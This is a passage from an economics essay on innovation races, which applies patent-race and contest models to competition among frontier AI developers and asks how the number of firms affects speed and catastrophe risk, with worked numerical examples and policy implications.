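# Innovation races, market structure and public risk: what the economics implies for competition among frontier AI developers

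## What an innovation race with a shared risk consists of

In an innovation race, firms spend resources to reach an invention before their rivals, and those that arrive earlier earn more. Economists began to model such races in the late 1970s with patents in mind. Belleflamme (2014), in *Patent races*, describes the standard case, in which two or more firms pursue the same new product or process and each chooses how much to spend on research in the hope of filing first. The policy question is whether these firms do more or less research than society would want.

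A newer group of economic models adds a danger to the race. In these models, the firms are frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Their haste may cause a catastrophe (some authors say doom, disaster or ruin) that destroys all their businesses and harms everyone else too. The economic models differ on how the danger depends on market structure, meaning how many firms compete, how unequal they are, and how easily others can enter. But they share the same few parts: firms, a prize, a choice between speed and safety, and a chance of catastrophe.

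### The prize and the contest for it

The prize is what a firm gains by arriving first instead of later, which may be the whole market or only a larger share of it. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) assumes that every surviving lab receives an equal stake and that the winner receives an extra sum worth three such stakes. With three labs, half of the industry's value then depends on who wins.

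Part of the prize is a first-mover advantage, which comes from releasing earlier. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list several sources for it: patents and secrecy, customers' difficulty in switching, and early access to scarce hardware, data and talent. They also note that latecomers have advantages, since they can copy the leader's research and wait for regulations to settle. If first-mover advantages in AI turn out to be weak, developers have less reason to hurry and much of the worry about racing goes away. Askell and her co-authors add that AI development may have no endpoint, only a perpetual effort to stay ahead. In Gan's model, however, the race ends with a system that surpasses human scientists in every domain.

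Effort rarely buys the prize outright, so economists use a contest function, a formula that turns the efforts of all the contestants into each one's chance of winning. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, review the common forms. The most popular, which economists know as the Tullock form, works with ratios. If three firms make efforts x₁, x₂ and x₃, firm 1 wins with probability

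x₁^μ / (x₁^μ + x₂^μ + x₃^μ),

where μ measures how decisive effort is. Suppose firm 1 doubles its effort while its rivals stand still. With μ at 1 its chance rises from one third to one half, and with μ at 2 it rises to two thirds. As μ falls towards zero the contest becomes a lottery, and as μ grows without limit the firm with the greatest effort wins for certain. The same formula can describe shares of a market instead of chances of taking all of it.

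Gan uses the logit form, in which the odds depend on differences rather than ratios. In Gan's baseline, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against any given rival by 2.5, so a lab one year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55 percent of the time. If every lab arrived a year earlier, the odds would stay the same. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) reports that economists can derive both these contest models and the older patent races from a single tournament model by choosing the right kind of random noise.

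### Speed, safety and the hazard rate

Speed competes with safety because both draw on the same inputs. In Gan's model the main input is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that a lab uses. A lab can use compute to serve customers, to make models stronger, or to make them safer. At full speed, half goes to capability research and 5 percent to safety research. Gan fixes the safety share and lets labs choose only how much to put into capability. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, let firms divide scarce resources directly between speed and safety. More speed improves a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks), while more safety lowers the risk but delays AGI's arrival. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of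 dangerous technologies*, does not model timing. Each player decides how tightly to restrict its own technology, and looser restrictions make the product stronger and the catastrophe more likely.

Modellers track the danger over time with a hazard rate, the probability per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the monthly hazards gives the cumulative hazard. In Gan's example, twelve months at 1 percent each add up to 0.12. The probability of catastrophe over the year is then 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because the hazard in each month applies only if the catastrophe has not already happened.

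Slower development lowers the total risk only if safety research advances in the meantime. Gan separates the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, which accumulates each month, from the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. A slower lab reaches each new capability level with more safety knowledge, but it also spends more months at each level. When Gan switches off the growth of safety knowledge in the calibrated model, delay only adds months of exposure, and neither the racing labs nor a common rule would slow development.

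Models also differ considerably in whose conduct creates the danger. Gan adds up the hazards of all the labs. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the hazard depends only on the most capable firm. It is zero while that firm stays at or below a steadily rising safety threshold, and positive once the firm passes it. In Polborn's model, the least careful player determines the danger. A developer in second place therefore adds to the danger in Gan's model but not in Fudenberg and Koh's, and this difference can lead models to disagree about the effect of an extra competitor.

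### Equilibrium

The firms end up in an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no firm gains by changing its own choice alone. Gan's three racing labs are in equilibrium when each puts half of its compute into capability research and none would do better with a different share while the other two keep theirs.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that once the market is crowded enough, firms race in equilibrium even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago News, in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that firms do this because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

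Fudenberg and Koh find two equilibria when the hazard is moderate, one in which both firms race and another in which they hold back. In their model, firms observe each other and can change speed at any time, whereas the labs in Gan's model choose once and keep to that choice. When both outcomes are possible, we cannot tell from the model alone which one the firms will reach.

### Two spillovers

A developer that speeds up affects others in two ways that economists keep apart.

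Business stealing is the part of a firm's gain from moving faster that comes at its rivals' expense. The term comes from research on market entry. *Free entry and social inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986) uses it for the sales that established firms lose to a newcomer. The newcomer counts those sales as income, though society already had most of the benefit from them, so too many firms may enter. In one of the paper's examples, with identical products and straight-line demand, seven firms enter when the best number is three. Similarly, in a race for a fixed prize, a lab that gains a month on its rivals raises its own chance of winning by exactly as much as it lowers theirs, and the industry's total prize is no larger.

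That makes firms too fast from the industry's point of view, but not necessarily from society's, because research also has benefits that the firm paying for it cannot collect. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, separated the two effects in three decades of data on American firms. They used patents to measure how close each pair of firms was in technology, and sales to measure how close they were in product markets. A firm gained a great deal from research by firms with similar technology and lost less from research by its product-market rivals. They estimated that an extra dollar of research returns 58 percent to society and 14 percent to the firm that spends it. By that measure, ordinary companies do too little research, even after accounting for business stealing. The estimate covers only ordinary corporate research, though, and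 does not include the risk of a shared catastrophe.

The risk externality is the part of the expected harm from a firm's choice that falls on others and the firm does not pay for. It makes firms too careless from everyone's point of view. Askell and colleagues illustrate it with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault. Faulty brakes endanger pedestrians and other drivers as well as the car's buyers, and a carmaker that does not pay for that harm will spend too little on preventing it. In the textbook case, a third party bears all of the harm, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that an AI catastrophe would also harm the developers in the race. Each developer therefore has some reason to be careful, but it still ignores the harm to its rivals and everyone else.

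### Three benchmarks in one example

Suppose three equal developers would each lose 100 in a catastrophe and outsiders would lose 700, for a total of 1,000. One developer considers a shortcut in testing that would bring its next model out sooner but add one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. The added expected harm is one percent of each loss, which comes to 1 for the developer, 2 for its two rivals combined and 7 for outsiders.

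The earlier release also brings gains, shown here with illustrative numbers. It is worth 5 to the developer, but 3 of that is business taken from its rivals. Customers, who count among the outsiders, gain 2 from having the model sooner.

| | Gain from speed | Expected harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer taking the shortcut | +5 | −1 | +4 |
| Its two rivals together | −3 | −2 | −5 |
| Outsiders, customers included | +2 | −7 | −5 |
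| Everyone | +4 | −10 | −6 |

The private choice is to take the shortcut, because the developer counts only its own row. The joint-profit benchmark is the choice that would maximise the competitors' combined profit, leaving out everyone else. Adding the rivals' row gives a combined loss of 1, so the shortcut fails this benchmark. The social optimum is the choice that would be best once consumers and outsiders count too. It also excludes the shortcut, because the total loss is then 6.

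All three developers face the same payoffs. If they all take shortcuts and the effects add up, each gains 4 from its own shortcut and loses a total of 5 from its two rivals' shortcuts, so each ends up 1 worse off than if nobody had taken one. But a developer that gave up its own shortcut while its rivals kept theirs would lose another 4, so all three taking shortcuts is an equilibrium. Outsiders lose a total of 15.

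Here the joint-profit benchmark and the social optimum agree, but small changes to the numbers would make them differ. If customers gained 12 from the earlier release instead of 2, the shortcut would leave society 4 better off, but the three developers, deciding jointly, would still refuse it. If instead the developer's gain of 5 took nothing from its rivals, the three would jointly approve the shortcut, since they gain 5 and risk only 3, but society would lose 3. An agreement among developers can thus be too cautious for the public if it ignores customers' gains, or too reckless if it ignores harm to others.

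Many economists who write about AI compare equilibrium only with the joint-profit benchmark. Gan does so, but warns that this benchmark omits both the benefit to consumers and any losses beyond the labs' own stakes. Gan's three labs finish the last stretch of development in 18 months, compared with 69 under a common rule, but 69 months is the best pace for the labs themselves. Fudenberg and Koh also count only the firms' lost profits, and note that firms would find restraint easier if they took some of society's losses into account. Their companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), compares rivals' stopping points with a monopolist's, and a monopolist has no more reason than a cartel to weigh the 700. Polborn too counts only the players' own losses. When any of these economists finds that competition makes firms go too fast, they mean too fast for the firms' own good.

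### The developers in late 2026

There is no official list of frontier developers. Gan names six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary set of safety controls and audits, on September 29, 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Nvidia is included mainly as a chipmaker, which leaves five developers. All six signatories are American, and Gan leaves foreign rivals out of the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a looser count of 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework, a plan for managing the risks of more capable models, during 2025. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms and Gan's baseline has three, so neither closely matches the actual number of developers. But all of these counts are small enough for one developer's choice to change the prospects of the others.

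### Five views

Economists and others draw different conclusions from these ingredients. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that more developers mean more danger, because each added firm leads the others to move resources from safety to speed. Polborn, a co-author of that paper, had concluded in solo work a year earlier that two rivals are enough to make a race reckless and that additional rivals make it less so. Others argue that competition protects the public, since customers can leave a careless developer for a careful one, and that concentration is the larger danger. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect incumbents.

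Fudenberg and Koh also show that rivals can sometimes restrain themselves without a government. They call this pacing, which means developing capability no faster than safety work can keep up. The remaining view is that policy should put a price on the harm, for instance through liability law, instead of regulating the number of firms. The developer in the example would then face a cost of 10 for its shortcut instead of 1.

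## How the number of competitors affects the speed of innovation

Economists have argued since the 1940s about whether innovation comes faster from a few large firms or from many competing ones. Their models give different answers because they make different assumptions about when firms pay for research, what the losers of a race keep and how hard it is for new firms to enter. We can check each of these assumptions against the AI industry.

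### Schumpeter and Arrow

In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), the economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that large firms with market power drive technical progress because they offer a more stable base for research and capture more of the benefit. A cheaper way of making a product is worth more to a firm that sells a million units than to one that sells a thousand. If many small rivals can copy the method at once, none of them earns back what it spent finding it. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) surveys the debate that followed.

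Arrow (1962) proved in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that an inventor facing a competitive industry always has a larger incentive to invent than a monopolist does, provided that nobody can use the invention without paying and that only the monopolist can invent in the monopolised industry. The monopolist already earns a profit, so it gains only the amount by which the invention raises that profit. Suppose a product costs 10 to make, an invention cuts the cost to 8, and the number of units buyers take is 20 minus the price. A monopolist sells 5 units before the invention for a profit of 25 and 6 units afterwards for a profit of 36, so the invention is worth 11 to it. In a competitive industry the price is 10 and buyers take 10 units, so an inventor can charge the producers a royalty of 2 per unit and collect 20.

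Both conditions matter. If outsiders can invent too, a monopolist may spend heavily on preemption, which means moving early only to stop a rival from moving first. If inventors cannot keep others from using similar ideas, Gilbert finds that more competition generally weakens the incentive to innovate, as Schumpeter expected. In models with exclusive rights, more competition generally strengthens that incentive. Gilbert notes important exceptions to both patterns.

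### Two ways of paying for a race

Arrow compared incentives without modelling a contest. Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) models several identical firms racing for one prize. Each firm buys an arrival rate, which is its hazard rate of making the discovery. A firm working alone at a rate of 0.5 a year would take two years on average. The firms' rates add up, so with two such firms the first discovery would take one year on average.

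In Loury's model, each firm pays all its research costs at the start. In a comment on Arrow's paper, C. J. Hitch of the RAND Corporation described a real contest of this kind. Before the Second World War, the US Army Air Corps would announce a competition for a new aircraft, and companies would build prototypes with their own money. Only the winner got a production contract, and the other companies lost what they had spent.

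Write h for a firm's own arrival rate, a for its rivals' combined rate, r for the discount rate, V for the prize and x for the cost of research. Loury's firm then expects

V·h / (a + h + r) − x.

The fraction is the firm's chance of winning, discounted for the wait. A new rival raises a, which makes the firm less likely to win but does not change its research cost x. When two or more equal firms are already competing, another rival therefore leads each of them to spend less on research. The industry still innovates faster, because the new firm speeds it up by more than the others' cuts slow it down.

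Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed one assumption. Apart from a fixed fee for entering, their firms pay for research as they go and stop when anyone makes the discovery. While the race lasts, a firm expects V·h − x a year: its chance of the prize, less its running cost. The race ends at rate a + h and discounting shrinks later years at rate r, so the firm's place in the race is worth

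(V·h − x) / (a + h + r).

When firms pay for research only until one of them makes the discovery, a new rival lowers each firm's expected cost as well as its expected prize, because the discovery is likely to come sooner. Each firm responds by working harder.

### The race with numbers

To see why, take a prize of 1, a discount rate of 0.1 and a running cost of h²/2 a year, and leave out the entry fee. The value of a place in the race is

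π = (h − h²/2) / (a + h + 0.1).

The firm takes a as given and chooses h. At the best choice a small change in h leaves π unchanged, so the derivative is zero. This gives the first-order condition

(1 − h)(a + h + 0.1) = h − h²/2.

Dividing both sides by (a + h + 0.1) turns the right-hand side into π, which leaves h = 1 − π.

The left side of this last equation, h, is the marginal cost of effort, since the slope of h²/2 is h. The right side is the firm's net gain from discovery, because the firm wins the prize of 1 but gives up its place in the race, which was worth π. A firm with no rivals has a valuable place and less reason to hurry. Each new rival makes that place worth less, so the firm loses less by ending the race quickly.

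In equilibrium all n firms choose the same rate, so a = (n − 1)h. For two firms the condition becomes 1.5h² − 0.9h − 0.1 = 0, so h is about 0.70. The table compares this race with Loury's version, in which each firm pays h²/2 once at the start.

| Firms | Paying until discovery: rate per firm | Average wait | Paying at the start: rate per firm | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 2.8 years | 0.40 | 2.5 years |
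| 2 | 0.70 | 8.6 months | 0.50 | 12 months |
| 5 | 0.89 | 2.7 months | 0.39 | 6.1 months |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.3 months | 0.30 | 4.1 months |

The levels in the two halves are not comparable, because h²/2 is a yearly cost in one and a single payment in the other, but the directions of change are. When firms pay until discovery, each works harder as rivals join. When they pay at the start, each firm's effort falls as the number of firms rises beyond two. A lone firm can do less than either of two rivals, as it does here, because it has nobody to beat. In both cases, the wait for discovery gets shorter as firms join.

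In the Lee-Wilde race, two firms that set their rates together to maximise joint profit would choose only 0.27 each. Their combined expected value would be 0.73, compared with 0.61 when they race, because part of each firm's extra effort in the race is only business stealing.

### Too fast, and too many firms

Society may benefit from a faster race even when the firms would earn more from a slower one. Suppose the invention in the example is worth 3 to society and the winner still collects 1. A lone firm then works too slowly, at 0.36 when the best rate for society is 0.68, while two rivals work too fast, at 0.70 each when the best rate for society is 0.50 each. The two rivals' speed would be right for society if the invention were worth about 5.5 times the prize.

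Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, similarly concluded that competition in research raises the level of innovation, possibly beyond the social optimum. Competition in selling the current product lowers it compared with monopoly, so the effect of more competition depends on where it takes place. They also found that firms may do research too fast while taking too little risk, where risk means the chance that a research project fails, not a danger to outsiders.

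Free entry adds to the waste. In Loury's model, firms keep joining as long as they expect a profit, so more firms enter than is best for society. *On the Direction of Innovation* explains that a newcomer looks at the average value of being in the race, which is higher than the value that one more firm adds.

In the Lee-Wilde example, suppose each firm must also pay 0.1 to enter. Five firms enter, because with five in the race entry is worth 0.108 to each before the fee. A sixth would stay out because entry would be worth only 0.089 to it. After fees, the five together keep 0.04 of a prize worth 1, whereas one firm alone would have kept 0.54. If the invention is worth no more to society than to the winner, the other four entrants use up nearly all of its net value to get it about two and a half years sooner.

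### Results that cut the other way

In these models, each firm runs a single research project. Sah and Stiglitz (1986) let each firm run as many as it likes in *The Invariance of R&D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, and found that the number of competitors no longer affected the speed of innovation.

Their model doesn't include timing, only whether each project succeeds or fails. If only one firm succeeds, it earns a monopoly profit. If two or more succeed, they undercut each other until the price falls to cost (economists call this Bertrand competition), and all the benefit goes to consumers.

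Suppose each project costs 5 and has a 20 percent chance of success, and a sole inventor earns 100. A firm profits from adding a project only if that project succeeds and every other project fails. If a rival's project also succeeds, the profit vanishes, and if another of the firm's own projects succeeds, the firm would have earned the profit anyway. So the expected return on an additional project is the same whoever owns the others. The seventh project's expected return is 5.2, which exceeds its cost, but the eighth's would be only 4.2. The industry therefore runs seven projects, with a 79 percent chance of at least one success, whether one firm owns them all or seven firms own one each.

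If consumers would gain 200 from the invention at a competitive price, society would want ten projects, so seven is also too few. The number of firms still matters to consumers because, when more firms own the projects, two of them are more likely to succeed and bring the price down.

Sah and Stiglitz warn that their welfare comparisons will not generally hold when price competition is less intense, and that they left out learning between projects within a firm. The invariance itself depends on a second success being worth nothing, which is a poor description of an industry where several firms sell similar products at a profit.

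Arrow had other reasons to expect too little research. Investors avoid risky projects, and insurance doesn't solve this because a firm insured against failure would try less hard to succeed. A large corporation with many small projects can partly insure itself, which supports Schumpeter's view. Inventors also cannot charge everyone who learns from their inventions, and charging other researchers who build on them is especially hard. Any price on knowledge that costs nothing to share also leads people to use it too little. Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research. The estimate by Lucking and colleagues in the previous section, that research returns about four times as much to society as to the firm, fits Arrow's view better than the view that innovation races are wasteful.

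The evidence on market structure is less clear. Gilbert finds modest support for the idea that large firms profit more from better production methods. There is little evidence that monopoly encourages new products, and some evidence that competition does.

Philippe Aghion and four co-authors (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, offered a way to reconcile the two sides. Using patents of British listed companies from 1973 to 1994, they found an inverted U: innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell. In their explanation, competition pushes firms that are level with each other to innovate to get ahead, but it discourages firms that have fallen behind, because catching up earns them less. Aamir Hashmi (2013) instead found a mildly negative relation among American manufacturers. To explain the difference, he suggested that British firms may have been closer to one another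 technologically. We therefore cannot take the peak of the British curve as the right amount of competition for another industry.

There is a further difficulty with all such comparisons, because research also shapes the market. Levin and Reiss (1984), in *Tests of a Schumpeterian Model of R&D and Market Structure*, start from another model by Dasgupta and Stiglitz in which firms enter until profits are gone. In its simplest form,

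1/n = ε × R,

where n is the number of firms, R is the share of sales that the industry spends on research, and ε is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by one percent. If ε is 2, an industry that spends 10 percent of sales on research has room for five firms, and one that spends 25 percent has room for two. Concentration and heavy research spending then go together, but neither causes the other. Both follow from a technology that rewards large research budgets.

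### What carries over to frontier AI

The cost of compute fits both race models, at different stages. A developer that builds a data centre, or signs a contract it must pay regardless of the outcome, has committed the money before the race is decided, as in Loury's model. A developer that rents chips by the month and can stop is closer to Lee and Wilde's model. Even chips a developer owns have a running cost if they could serve paying customers instead, as in Gan's model.

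So we should expect a new rival to have two effects. It may discourage the other developers from building as much capacity, since each is less likely to win. But it also gives each of them a reason to put more of its existing capacity into research. The first effect could take years to appear, while the second could appear within months. In both race models, adding a rival still brings the first discovery sooner.

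A newcomer to frontier AI needs a great deal of compute and skilled staff before it can compete. In the example, raising the entry fee from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the number of firms from five to two. Hitch saw high costs limit competition in military aircraft too. By about 1960 a new vehicle cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion to develop, which was more than an aircraft company could risk on its own. Companies competed with drawings and estimates instead of prototypes, which rewarded optimism, and the Air Force usually paid to develop only the winning design. High costs therefore make the excess entry Loury describes unlikely in frontier AI. Existing developers would still compete, though, and in the example most of the acceleration comes from adding the second firm.

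The standard models of equal rivals assume that the winner takes everything and that there are no spillovers, meaning firms learn nothing from one another's research (Reinganum 1989, *The Timing of Innovation*). Of the models' assumptions, winner-takes-all fits AI development worst, because a developer that releases second can still sell its model. If the loser in the two-firm Lee-Wilde example receives half as much as the winner, each firm's rate falls from 0.70 to 0.42. AI developers also learn from one another, and they may face a long series of releases, whereas the models end with one discovery.

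None of the patent-race models includes a catastrophe. An early invention is always good in them, and the only harm from haste is wasted research money. Suppose each firm in the Lee-Wilde example also creates a catastrophe hazard of 0.2h² a year, so that doubling its speed, h, quadruples the hazard. A catastrophe ends the race, and nobody gets the prize.

| | Rate per firm | Chance that catastrophe comes before the invention |
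|---|---|---|
| One firm | 0.31 | 6% |
| Two rivals | 0.65 | 11% |
| Five rivals | 0.87 | 15% |
| Two firms maximising joint profit | 0.23 | 4% |

The danger barely slows the two rivals, whose rate was 0.70 without it. Each risks only its own expected winnings, which its rival may take anyway.

But the result depends on how the hazard rises with speed. If doubling the speed only doubled the hazard, the firms would face twice the hazard for half as long, so the chance of catastrophe before the invention would be the same for one firm as for five, whatever their speed. The patent-race results therefore give us a reason to expect more developers to bring faster development, but expecting them to bring more danger requires a further assumption about safety.

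## The view that more developers make the race more dangerous

The view that more developers mean more danger assumes that a developer can gain speed by giving up safety, an assumption the patent-race models don't make. Each new rival then gives the others another reason to do so. Two papers, thirteen years apart, develop this idea.

### Capability minus safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a catastrophe with probability 1 − s. The other teams' safety levels don't affect this probability, because their AI is never built.

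The ceiling µ measures how much capability counts compared with risk-taking. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. That makes up for the largest possible capability gap between teams if µ is 1, but only a sixth of it if µ is 6.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if anyone causes a catastrophe. Armstrong and his co-authors call e "enmity". At e = 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a catastrophe. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same idea to firms, where low enmity can mean a weak first-mover advantage. A firm that would earn half as much from a rival's success as from its own has an e of 0.5.

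The danger depends on what the teams know about capabilities. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

All teams then face the same choice, so in equilibrium they pick the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε.

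- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, however many rivals it has.
- Winning is worth s to the team, and losing to an equally safe rival is worth s(1 − e). The difference is se, so the cut brings an expected gain of ε × se/µ.
- If the team wins, its AI is now more likely to cause a catastrophe, by ε. It wins with probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives s = µ/(en). The probability of catastrophe is therefore

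1 − µ/(en) when µ < en,

and zero otherwise, because the teams then choose complete safety.

With e = 1 and µ = 1, the risk is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. If every team is at s = 0.5 and one cuts its safety by a percentage point, its chance of winning rises by one point, which raises its expected payoff by 0.005. With one rival, the added risk also lowers its expected payoff by 0.005, so it has no reason to cut further. With four rivals, the loss is only 0.002, because the team is less likely to be the one whose AI gets built. All five teams therefore keep cutting until s reaches 0.2.

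### When teams know how capable they are

In the private-information case, each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals'. More capable teams can afford more precautions. They choose s = x/k, where k = en − e + 1, and complete safety once x reaches k. The most capable team always wins, and the probability of catastrophe is

1 − nµ/((n + 1)k) when µ < k, and kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise.

In the public-information case, every team knows every capability. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then gain about s − Δ by winning, compared with s(1 − e) by letting the leader win. The leader can therefore choose s = Δ/e, the highest level at which the second team has no reason to overtake it, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. The probability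 of catastrophe is

1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) when µ < e.

When µ is at least e, some leaders are far enough ahead to be completely safe, and the formula has an extra term, (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ). Adding teams always raises the risk in this case because it narrows the expected gap between the top two, which is µ/(n + 1).

The table gives the probability of catastrophe when e is 0.5.

| What teams know | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 6, two teams | µ = 6, five teams |
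|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 19% |

Five teams are safer than two in only one comparison, when each team knows only its own capability and µ is 6. A team then takes risks only if its capability is below k, which is 1.5 with two teams and 3 with five. Since the most capable team wins, there is no danger unless every team is below k. The probability of that is 1/16 with two teams and 1/32 with five. When it happens, the most capable of five teams tends to be proportionally closer to k than the most capable of two, so the average risk from the winner is one in six instead of one in three. Multiplying the probability by the average risk gives an overall risk of 0.5 percent for five teams and 2.1 percent for two.

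When µ is 1, no team can reach the line, so this protection disappears. Extra rivals then mainly raise k, which makes a team of any given capability less careful. The risks with two teams and with five are equal at a µ of about 3.8, where both are about 5 percent. At this level of enmity, going from two teams to five therefore reduces the risk only where it is already small.

Armstrong and his co-authors also concluded that teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh have since found, however, that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. In the journal version, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) recommend acting on their results only if those results "persist in more realistic models and analysis".

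### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues replaced the scores with a budget that each firm divides between speed and safety. In their model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry as a whole puts more of it into speed and less into safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives.

Their finding that firms race even though they expect to lose holds only when the number of firms exceeds a critical level. Below that level, each firm expects to gain from AGI.

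A small example, separate from their model, shows how this can happen. Each firm puts a share z of its resources into speed, and its chance of winning is its share of the industry's total speed. The winner's AGI causes a catastrophe with probability z. A safe win gives the winner a payoff of 1 and the others 0, while a catastrophe gives every firm −1.

Suppose a firm raises z slightly. Its chance of winning rises at a rate of (n − 1)/(n²z), and winning instead of losing to an equally careless rival is worth 1 − z. But if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n, it is more likely to turn a gain of 1 into a loss of 1. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

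z = (n − 1)/(3n − 1).

With two firms, the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent and each firm has a 40 percent chance of winning safely, so each expects to gain 0.20. With three, the risk and each firm's chance of a safe win are both 25 percent, so the firms expect to break even. With five, the risk is 29 percent and each firm's chance of a safe win is only 14 percent, for an expected loss of 0.14. But a firm that dropped out would still face a 27 percent risk from the four remaining rivals and would have no chance of the prize, so its expected loss would nearly double.

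Two developers may be enough to make the race dangerous. In the two-player model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the shared risk cancels out when each side compares moving first with waiting, because the catastrophe would hit it either way.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but whether it raises or lowers the chance that AGI is catastrophic depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. The University of Chicago's public policy school reports in its account of the paper that extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms (UChicago Harris, 2026).

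The example produces the same reversal once firms discount the future. Suppose the discount rate is 10 percent a year and a firm that devoted all its resources to speed would take a year on average to reach AGI. Doubling every firm's resources then lowers the risk from 21.4 to 20.8 percent with two firms, leaves it at 25 percent with three, and raises it from 28.2 to 28.4 percent with five.

The changes are small and depend on whether firms expect to gain or lose from AGI. Two firms expect to gain and are impatient for it, so they hurry a little more. With more resources, AGI is closer anyway, so their impatience matters less. Five firms expect to lose, so they value delay and hold back slightly. With more resources, they can delay AGI less, so they hold back less.

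### What the model implies for policy

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that four kinds of policy can improve welfare in some environments: consolidation, regulation of resources, mechanisms that let firms commit to caution, and entry by a cautious public developer.

Consolidation leaves fewer firms sharing the pool. Armstrong and his co-authors also favoured mergers as the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that governments could limit the number of competitors and support those that remain, so that they can work on both safety and new capability.

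Limits on computing power are harder to judge because they would make AGI safer if the number of firms is above the critical number, but could make it more dangerous if it is below. A regulator would therefore need to know which side the industry is on. In the example, the critical number depends on how much a firm would lose from a catastrophe compared with what it would gain from a safe win. It is three if the loss equals the gain, and six if the loss is only a quarter of the gain. The five frontier developers that signed the September accord would be above the critical number in the first case and below it in the second. Estimates of a firm's losses from a catastrophe are hardly precise enough to tell which case applies.

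If one firm can convincingly commit to going slower and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's model, though, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down only if the winner's extra prize is large compared with what every surviving lab keeps. If the extra prize is small, they speed up. With three labs, the extra prize must be more than three times what each lab keeps for rivals to slow down. Gan's baseline is exactly at that threshold, so a small act of restraint there doesn't change rivals' speed.

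Although some economists warn against extra competitors, they recommend adding a cautious public project that would put safety before speed. They argue that it would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. A firm that loses to a safe rival is less likely to suffer a catastrophe, so it has less reason to fear losing. On this account, the danger depends on who joins the race as well as how many do.

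The model could also explain why some developers ask to be regulated while spending heavily on the race. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support common rules because they reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. Fudenberg and Koh report that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. Such remarks fit the model, but they are easy to make, and a company might also welcome rules that keep newcomers out.

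### How much depends on a sharp cut-off

In the race modelled by Armstrong and his co-authors, the highest score is certain to win. A 2018 forum post, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, written partly with Nuño Sempere, argues that this kind of cut-off drives the race to the bottom. If two players have equal resources and whoever spends more on capability wins, a player who is just behind can win the whole prize by moving a tiny amount of money from safety to capability. That player gains a lot and gives up almost no safety, so the move is always worthwhile, and the other player then faces the same temptation.

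The post replaces the cut-off with a chance of winning that rises gradually. A player should then move resources from safety to capability only if

(relative fall in its chance of a safe AI) / (relative rise in its chance of winning) < (relative loss if the rival wins).

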